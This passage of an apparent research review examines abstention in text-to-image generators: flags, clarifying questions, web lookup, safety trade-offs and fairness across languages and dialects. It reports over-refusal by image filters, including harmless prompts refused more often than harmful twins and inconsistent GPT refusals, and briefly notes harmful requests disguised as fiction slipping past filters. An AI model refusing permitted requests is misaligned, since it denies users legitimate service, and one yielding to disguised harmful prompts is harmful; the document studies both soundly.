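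A service can't tell from the word "Greagoft" alone whether the user mistyped or wants to see what happens. Under the decision rule, declining does more harm to the second user. A button that generates the picture anyway would let users choose and reduce the harm of a mistaken decline to one extra click. If most users whose good prompts were declined pressed the button, the rating *a* could be much higher than for a refusal without the button.

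### Flagging the word

Declining and drawing are not the only options. A service can also draw the picture and flag the word, ask the user a question, or look the word up. Each of these has its own cost in time and annoyance. Let p be the chance of a default image if the system simply draws, p′ the chance after the extra step, and k the cost of that step in rating points. On the survey's figures, the step is worthwhile when

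2.2 · (p − p′) > k

Among the prompts that the microscopy gate declines, the chance of a default image, p, is 0.38. A question that halved p would gain about 0.42 points, so it would be worth asking if interrupting users lost less than that. Among all prompts, p is only 0.05, and halving it gains 0.055 points, which is too little to justify questioning everyone. The detector is therefore still useful, but its mistakes become much less harmful, because a wrongly flagged user has to read a note or answer a question but still gets a picture.

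The simplest step is to return the picture with a note about the word. Simonen and colleagues recommend that interfaces show which parts of a prompt the model can and can't interpret, using gentle cues that don't interrupt the user's work. They also suggest that a system could substitute the nearest concept it can draw and tell the user about the substitution. They didn't test either idea.

Flags would help most when users overlook a mistake, but they could also reduce satisfaction in those cases. People rated the picture without a proper raven at 4.9. A note that the model hadn't recognised "raven" might make them look again and lower their rating, even though they would know more about the picture. A service that judged flags by satisfaction alone might therefore remove them.

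A flag also has to identify the right word in the prompt. PUNC and EMoE score only the whole prompt, so the object-by-object check by Betti and colleagues would work better here.

### Asking a question

Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind built and tested a system that asks users about their prompts (*Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*). A language model turns the prompt into a *belief graph*, which lists the things likely to be in the picture, their properties and their relationships. Each entry has a probability and an importance score. For a prompt about breakfast on a wooden table, the graph might include a 9% chance that the food is American and a 35% chance that there is a fork.

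They built three versions. The first multiplies each entry's importance by its uncertainty and asks a multiple-choice question about the entry with the highest result. The second gives the graph to a language model, which writes the question. In the third, the language model chooses a question without the graph, using only the conversation so far and some principles for good questions, such as not asking for information the user has already provided. After each answer, the language model adds the new details to the prompt.

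The researchers tested the system with a second language model playing the user. This model had a detailed description of a target picture, and the conversation began with a short version of it. After 15 questions, the third version's pictures matched the full description much better than pictures drawn from the short prompt alone. An automatic score of the match rose from 0.30 to 0.78 on captions of everyday photographs, and from 0.35 to 0.96 on 30 scenes chosen to represent the work of artists and designers.

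Human raters then ranked four pictures by how close they came to the target, one from each of the three question-asking versions and one drawn without questions. Hahn and colleagues report that a picture from one of the question-asking versions came first in more than 80% of cases, but random rankings would have given 75%. When raters judged content, the picture drawn without questions came first in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The advantage of asking questions was clearer for style, where the picture drawn without them came first in 3% to 16% of cases.

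The simulated user also answered all 15 questions, which real users probably wouldn't do without complaint. Two of the automatic scores levelled off or fell after about ten questions anyway. Raters found faults in at most 14% of the questions, most often that they were too long or brought no new information.

In a separate survey of 143 people who regularly make pictures with AI, 59.5% said that clarifying questions were likely or very likely to help them, and another 31.5% said only that they "could help". Respondents judged a description of the feature without trying it. In the same survey, 55% said that they were frequently or very frequently frustrated by how many attempts a picture takes. If a question saves a failed attempt, its cost k may be small or even negative.

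The larger problem for unfamiliar prompts is that the system bases its questions on the language model's uncertainty about what the user wants. Hahn and colleagues point out that the belief graph, which represents this uncertainty, doesn't describe what the image model can draw. If the language model identifies *pagpag* as a dish of leftovers, it may have little uncertainty about the user's meaning, and the system may ask about the colour of the plate even if the image model can't draw the dish.

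A question about an unfamiliar word would have to be open-ended, for example "I may not be able to draw *pagpag*. Can you describe what it looks like?" This works if the user can describe the thing in words that the image model knows, such as pieces of fried chicken on a plate. It can't work for a particular person's face. It is also a bigger interruption than a multiple-choice question, because the user has to write a description.

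A service also has to decide when to stop asking. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues used Conf-Gen, their method for guarantees on generated outputs, to control this in a chatbot, using a dataset of ambiguous questions with clarifications. At each step, a language model scored how ambiguous the current question was, and the chatbot either answered or asked for another detail. A conversation counted as a success if the question was no longer ambiguous when the chatbot answered, and the researchers calibrated the ambiguity threshold so that the share of successes met a target. Higher targets led to more questions, though the chatbot didn't always ask as many as possible.

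The test involved only text, and the guarantee covers whether the chatbot asked enough questions, not whether its answer was right. An image service could use the same design but define success differently, for example as reaching a prompt whose important words the image model can all draw. It would also need a response for users who can't describe what they want any better, and a refusal would work well there.

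### Looking the word up

A system that looks the word up doesn't have to interrupt the user. *World-to-Image* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2025) added web search to the open image generator OmniGen2 without retraining it. The system first draws a picture from the prompt as written. A controlling language model, GPT-4o, examines the result and decides whether to reword the prompt, search the web for reference pictures, or do both. OmniGen2 then draws again with any new wording and references. The system repeats this up to twice by default and returns the picture with the best score.

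The researchers wrote 100 prompts about things the generator was unlikely to have learned, with 20 each on memes, recent news, popular culture, celebrities and artists, and niche concepts. A language model graded how accurately each picture followed its prompt, on a scale up to 100.

| System | Niche prompts | Ordinary prompts, DiffusionDB | Ordinary prompts, Lexica |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGen2 alone | 75.5 | 81.9 | 83.6 |
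| OmniGen2 with a prompt rewriter | 79.0 | 82.8 | 84.7 |
| World-to-Image | 86.8 | 87.4 | 89.8 |

On niche prompts, World-to-Image scored 11.3 points higher than OmniGen2 alone. A rewriter that changed only the text gained 3.5 points with the same generator. The best score among text-only rewriters was 79.7, with a different generator. This fits the idea that better wording can't supply visual knowledge the model lacks.

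Not all of the 11.3 points come from looking things up. World-to-Image also gained 5.5 and 6.2 points on two collections of ordinary prompts, which seldom need outside knowledge. Part of the improvement probably comes from drawing several pictures and keeping the best. A language model helps to choose the best picture by checking for each important element of the prompt, which may raise the grade because the grader is also a language model. A grade of 86.8 doesn't mean that 86.8% of the pictures were right.

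Looking things up can mean generating up to three pictures per prompt instead of one, plus searches and calls to the language model. Wang and colleagues found that needless searches can also make pictures worse. World-to-Image reduces this risk by generating a picture first and searching only if the result looks doubtful. The controlling model still has to detect the problem, and it may accept a picture of a bowl of noodles if it also lacks information about *pagpag*.

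The best action therefore depends on why the word is unfamiliar. A translator can handle *hevonen*, because Midjourney can draw a horse. A search can find pictures of *pagpag* or a new mascot. Neither helps with an invented character such as Shelan Creswell, but since no single picture of her is correct, asking the user about her age, clothes and surroundings would give the model enough to draw. For a corrupted word such as *Shuttastfr*, the service should ask what the user meant to type. Declining makes most sense when the search finds nothing and the user has nothing to add, or when the subject is a real person whose likeness the service won't copy from the web.

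## What would abstention do for safety, and who would lose service?

Abstention depends on whether the image model can draw what the user asked for, while a policy refusal depends on whether anyone should draw it. That gives four kinds of prompt:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A dog on a beach: both checks should let it through | A realistic corpse beside a bloody dagger: only the content policy should stop it |
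| Unfamiliar | A plate of *pagpag*: only abstention should stop it | A fake picture that humiliates a private person whose face the model never learned: both should stop it |

A service should tell the user which check stopped a prompt, because the remedy depends on the check. A button that lets users overrule an abstention must not override the content policy, and the service must rerun the policy check on any reworded prompt.

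### Harmful requests that the model understands

An abstaining system would miss many harmful requests because the model has learned to draw what they describe. In *MMDT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave eight text-to-image models plainly worded harmful instructions. Flux accepted every one, and an evaluation model judged 41.9% of its responses harmful. A model can usually interpret prompts like these, so even a perfect familiarity check would let them through.

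Abstention could block some harmful prompts without preventing any harm, because the model would have answered them with an irrelevant but harmless image, such as a woman with a bird on her head. Similarly, a model that refuses more prompts under its content policy doesn't necessarily produce fewer harmful images. When researchers disguised harmful instructions as innocent ones, for example by placing them in fiction, Amazon's Nova Canvas blocked 32.2% and DALL-E 2 only 11.9%. Yet Nova Canvas also had the higher rate of harmful images, at 15.3% compared with 6.9% for DALL-E 2.

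*Safety-relevant coverage* therefore needs two figures: the share of harmful requests that abstention stops, and the share of legitimate requests on sensitive subjects that the service still answers. Nobody has measured the first, but we can guess it from the PUNC gate's error rates on microscopy. If 5% of harmful prompts were unfamiliar, the gate would stop 7.7% of all harmful prompts, mostly familiar ones that it declined by mistake.

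Abstention is more useful when an image misleads without breaking a rule. A student who asks for a microscope image of diseased tissue may get one that looks plausible but is wrong, and a content filter would not catch the error. PUNC did best on microscopy, so a service for schools or laboratories might accept its mistakes. Abstention might also help when odd or invented wording causes a content filter to misclassify a request, since *Modal Aphasia* (2025) found that a refusal learned for a common word was weaker for a rare expression of the same thing.

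### Legitimate requests that content filters refuse

The second figure matters because existing filters already refuse many harmless prompts, a problem called *over-refusal*. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first large test of over-refusal in image generators, with 4,600 harmless prompts that look harmful.

They started from WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts for language models, and selected the harmless ones likely to provoke a refusal. GPT-4o sorted these into nine categories, and Gemini 2.0 Flash turned them into image requests. For example, a question about James Bond's driving licence number became a request for a picture of his driving record. The existing prompts about violence and discrimination were too mild or too silly, so Gemini wrote new ones, such as a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in Minecraft.

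Gemini then removed prompts that it judged harmful. Two of the researchers checked 100 prompts per category by hand and agreed with at least 92% of its "harmless" labels in every category. After removing near-duplicates, the team gave each prompt eight times to another model, Chameleon-7B, and kept those that it refused a minimum number of times, ranging from one for privacy to all eight for illegal activities. Because this process deliberately selected hard cases, the refusal rates below are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user meets a refusal.

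Cheng and colleagues tested 200 prompts per category, or 100 for the DALL-E 3 website, which they checked by hand. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts each system refused.

| Category | Imagen 3 | DALL-E 3, developer interface | DALL-E 3, website | FLUX1.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy of individuals | 36.0 | 7.5 | 88.0 | 14.5 |
| Public information about organisations | 17.5 | 22.0 | 91.0 | 3.0 |
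| Copyright | 9.5 | 5.5 | 47.0 | 3.0 |
| Discrimination | 13.0 | 11.0 | 28.0 | 34.5 |
| Self-harm | 18.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 35.0 |
| Sexual content | 68.0 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 62.0 |
| Illegal activities | 48.0 | 42.5 | 74.0 | 72.5 |
| Unethical and unsafe actions | 19.5 | 20.0 | 57.0 | 12.5 |
| Violence | 32.5 | 15.0 | 34.0 | 86.5 |

Refusal rates depend on what each model filters. FLUX1.1 Pro checks the finished picture for violence, sex and similar content, so it refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts about violence but only 3% of those about copyright. The two versions of DALL-E 3 probably share their filters, but Cheng and colleagues suspect OpenAI set stricter rules for the public website.

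A filter that refuses nothing would do very well on this test, so the researchers also had Gemini write a harmful version of each prompt. For example, a prompt for a stage production of *Macbeth* with a bloody dagger became a prompt for a photograph of a real crime scene. The researchers checked 200 of the harmful versions and found that only 4.5% were actually harmless.

| System | Harmless prompts served | Harmful prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused or answered with a harmless picture |
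|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 70.9% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| DALL-E 3, developer interface | 81.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| DALL-E 3, website | 48.3% | 76.3% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 64.1% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 98.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |

Safety and over-refusal rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.898. Cheng and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off, but in their table, DALL-E 3, accessed through the developer interface, served more harmless prompts than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro and also refused more harmful ones. A better filter can improve both safety and service, and the trade-off is greatest when a developer only makes the same filter stricter.

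The filters seem to have refused harmless prompts about illegal activities more often than harmful ones. The DALL-E 3 website refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones, and FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% and 58.4%. A harmless prompt for a video-game scene about planning heroin smuggling was refused, while its harmful twin, a realistic scene set in a warehouse, was accepted. Cheng and colleagues see this as a possible critical flaw in the filters. The way the prompts were selected may partly explain the gap, since Chameleon had refused every harmless prompt in this category eight times out of eight, and the harmful twins didn't have to meet that condition.

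Rewriting the prompts helped less than the refusal rates suggest. After Gemini reworded the harmless prompts about illegal activities, Imagen 3 refused 2% instead of 48%, but only 44% of the reworded prompts kept the original meaning. A rewriter that replaced unfamiliar words could likewise make a model decline less often by changing what people had asked for without telling them.

### Over-refusal in newer systems

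The systems tested in OVERT are old, and newer ones differ widely in how often they return no picture. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of stereotypes, sent 1,831 everyday prompts three times each to two newer models. GPT Image 2 returned no picture for 0.3% of the requests, and Google's Nano Banana 2 returned none for 21.2%. The rate for Nano Banana 2 was 44.0% for prompts about race, 29.9% for religion and 19.0% for professions.

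Nano Banana 2 returned no picture in all three attempts at a prompt describing a bartender "after taking a customer's order". Dai and colleagues treat the missing pictures as refusals and attribute them to the combination of a demographic noun and a request for a description. However, Google warns that some of its image models may return only text when a prompt is ambiguous, and several of the prompts that produced no picture, such as one about "Bangladesh's social environment toward women", hardly sound like requests for one. The interactive version of Nano Banana 2 did return text instead. Some of the 21.2% may therefore be a crude kind of abstention, but a user who gets no explanation can't tell whether the model abstained or refused.

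In image editing, filters block some harmless requests and miss many harmful pictures. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026), Gemini and GPT blocked 14.0% and 11.5% of harmless edits that touched on a risky theme, although the pictures were safe. When the picture itself contained content such as violence or hate and the instruction was neutral, such as improving the quality, they blocked only 24.2% and 22.4%. Evidently the words mattered more than the picture. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for interactive storytelling, reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital.

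### Adding a second gate

An abstention check would join several existing safety checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card describes text classifiers that screen the request, image classifiers that screen uploaded pictures, and an analysis of the finished image. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the newer model has the same basic protections, with some additions.

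Every extra gate makes mistakes of its own. Let *a* be the share of legitimate prompts that the policy filter refuses and *f* the share that the abstention gate declines. If the mistakes are independent, the service still answers

(1 − a) · (1 − f)

If one gate declines every prompt that the other declines, the system answers a share of 1 − max(*a*, *f*). If the gates never decline the same prompt, it answers 1 − *a* − *f*. In the next table, *f* is 5%, the share of familiar prompts that the PUNC gate declines, and *a* comes from measured refusal rates.

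| Policy filter | Served with that filter alone | Both gates, same mistakes | Both gates, independent mistakes | Both gates, different mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2, *IMPLICIT-Bench* prompts | 99.7% | 95.0% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| DALL-E 3 developer interface, *OVERT* prompts | 81.5% | 81.5% | 77.4% | 76.5% |
| DALL-E 3 website, *OVERT* prompts | 48.3% | 48.3% | 45.9% | 43.3% |

A policy filter and an abstention gate would probably make different mistakes. The filter wrongly blocks some prompts that mention "heroin" or "dagger", which any image model can draw, while the gate wrongly declines some prompts that contain rare names.

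The same arithmetic applies to harmful prompts. In the DALL-E 3 row, adding the second gate would raise the share of harmful prompts stopped from 57.2% to 59.3%, if the gates were independent and the image model had learned all the words in those prompts. Out of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 legitimate requests, the second gate would stop 21 more of the harmful ones and 41 more of the legitimate ones. These figures combine one system's filter with a detector tested on other models, but the direction is unlikely to change. The second gate doesn't detect harm, so here it declines mostly by mistake, and the better the policy filter already is, the larger the share of those mistakes that affects legitimate users. Abstention is therefore a poor safety measure, and the case for it has to rest on the wrong pictures it prevents.

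### Gains that don't reach every group

An average can also hide which groups the errors affect. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on five datasets and let them abstain when unsure. Average accuracy rose on all five as the classifiers answered less often, but the results were much worse for the group with the lowest accuracy.

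On language problems, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the classifier answered half of all cases, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. On chest X-rays, a classifier meant to spot fluid around the lungs had learned to look for the tubes doctors use to treat it. It did badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who may be undiagnosed, and declining to answer didn't reliably help them. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to name the hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier declined more cases.

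The explanation is how confident the classifier is when it is wrong. An answer's *margin* is the classifier's confidence if the answer is right, and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. Declining removes the answers with margins near zero. Jones and colleagues proved that for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions, including bell curves, declining more often raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

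In an invented example, the margins of two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 1 for the majority and −0.25 for the minority. The system answers when its confidence is at least 1.

| Group | Accuracy with no declines | Share answered after declines | Accuracy among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| Minority | 40% | 33% | 32% |

If the minority makes up a tenth of the inputs, overall accuracy rises from 80% to 91%, even though the minority gets fewer answers and a larger share of them are wrong. Overall accuracy alone is therefore a misleading measure of the system's success.

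As a remedy, Jones and colleagues trained the classifiers to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst, which made accuracy more equal across groups before the classifiers declined any cases. Declining then improved the worst group's accuracy too. The method requires knowing each training example's group, and an image service rarely knows that about its users. The experiments tested only classifiers, so they suggest a risk for image generators but don't measure it.

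### Which words a model knows in which language

For image generators, an obvious group is people who write in a language other than English. Saxon and Wang (2023) compared what nine models could draw in seven languages in *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models*. They translated 193 nouns for ordinary things, put each into a prompt of the form "a photograph of ___", and generated ten pictures per word. Their main score is the average CLIP similarity between the pictures for a translated word and those for the English word. For one model trained on Chinese, they compared with the Chinese word instead. The scores below are multiplied by 100.

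| Language | Average of nine models | Stable Diffusion 2 | AltDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67 | 76 | 64 |
| Spanish | 53 | 54 | 59 |
| German | 49 | 51 | 49 |
| Indonesian | 42 | 37 | 43 |
| Chinese | 38 | 34 | 55 |
| Japanese | 38 | 31 | 55 |
| Hebrew | 31 | 29 | 38 |

In a small test with two more complicated prompts, the researchers treated a similarity below 50, together with a low match to the English word, as a sign that a model lacked the concept. If a service used only the similarity threshold of 50, the typical Japanese word would fail with Stable Diffusion 2 but pass with AltDiffusion, whose developers trained it on Japanese. Who loses service would then depend on which languages the developer chose to train on. All nine models are several years old, so the scores are out of date.

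Some of the failures look like default images, though they predate the term by years. When prompted in Hebrew for a dog, an airplane or a face, several models returned vaguely Israeli-looking outdoor scenes regardless of the word. Saxon and Wang call these *generic collisions*. They measured how much a word's pictures resemble those for other words, and Hebrew scored worst. A score that rewards agreement between seeds might well pass such pictures. This would be the same problem as with the celebrity photographs, where the system is most confident when it is wrong.

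A gate can just as easily reject prompts that the model draws correctly. Stable Diffusion 2 could draw a rabbit from the Spanish word, snow from the Japanese and a guitar from the Indonesian. A gate that declined all non-English prompts would reject all three. So would PUNC in its word-matching form if the captioner wrote in English, because *conejo* and "rabbit" don't match as words even when the picture is correct.

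CLIP may be unreliable here too. *SoS* found that the CLIP score did worse than an image-only measure for every non-European language it tested. In *PaMuk-Bench* (2026), CLIP scored zero or almost zero in Hindi and Arabic on one vision-language task before further training. A gate built on CLIP could therefore be least accurate for the people whom the image model already serves poorly.

### One dialect word

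The problem also affects English speakers. In *DialectGen*, Zhou, An and colleagues (2025) replaced one word in each standard American English prompt with a word from another variety of English, such as "brinjal" for eggplant or "ang pow" for a red packet. Two speakers of the dialect had to agree that the meaning hadn't changed and that the prompt wasn't ambiguous. The table shows how much the replacement lowered an automatic score of the match between picture and meaning.

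| Variety of English | FLUX.1 [dev], short prompts | DALL-E 3 with its rewriter, short prompts | gpt-image-1, short prompts | gpt-image-1, longer prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | 10.8% | 6.5% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Singaporean | 32.6% | 12.7% | 12.0% | 10.2% |
| African American | 30.6% | 22.1% | 26.1% | 13.7% |
| Chicano | 44.6% | 26.9% | 26.1% | 10.6% |
| Indian | 42.6% | 23.1% | 26.5% | 16.0% |

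Results are hardly worse for British English, probably because the training data contain plenty of it. The test leaves out words with no American equivalent, such as the names of some local dishes, clothes and festivals. A gate might decline prompts containing these words even more often.

An abstention gate would also miss some dialect words. In African American English a "whip" can be a car, but DALL-E Mini missed that meaning in a prompt about a man driving his whip. The word is common and the model produces an image for it with high confidence, so neither a check on word frequency nor one on confidence would trigger abstention. Speakers of that dialect could be refused images when they use rare words, and still get the wrong image when they use a common word in its dialect sense.

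Policy refusals are uneven too. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) found that GPT refused requests to change photographs at different rates depending on whether they named gay or straight identities. When given the same request five times, GPT sometimes refused and sometimes complied.

### These users already get wrong pictures

But a Finnish speaker who types *hevonen* and gets a default image has already lost service, and without abstention nobody tells them. We can apply the PUNC gate, with its microscopy rates, to two groups of users, one with 1% unfamiliar prompts and one with 20%.

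| | Group with 1% unfamiliar | Group with 20% unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts declined | 5.5% | 15.8% |
| Good prompts declined, per 100 prompts | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Bad pictures received, per 100 prompts, without the gate | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| Bad pictures received, per 100 prompts, with the gate | 0.4 | 8.2 |

The second group gets almost three times as many declines as the first, but three-quarters of them are correct, and it loses slightly fewer good pictures. On these numbers, abstention helps the badly served group most.

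However, the calculation assumes that the gate wrongly declines 5% of familiar prompts in both groups, and the evidence on languages casts doubt on that assumption. If it wrongly declined 30% of the second group's familiar prompts, that group would lose 24 good pictures per 100 prompts to avoid 12 bad ones. A service would have to measure this rate separately for each language and dialect, with speakers judging the pictures, before it could claim that abstention was fair.

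Developers could also use declines to find what to fix. A service's records don't show when the model has returned a default image, but a log of declined words by language would be close to a list of things to teach the model. The repair may often be modest. Shi and colleagues found that two multilingual models had cultural knowledge that prompts failed to activate, and traced the relevant signals to a small set of neurons in a few layers. Zhou and colleagues retrained only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and raised its performance on five dialects to the level of standard American English, with almost no loss on the latter.

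But the log is only useful if someone acts on it. If no one does, people whose prompts keep failing may switch to English or leave, and their words will stop appearing in the log. To learn what those users need, a developer would do better to start from word lists that speakers have checked, as Zhou and colleagues did, and test the model before anyone is turned away.
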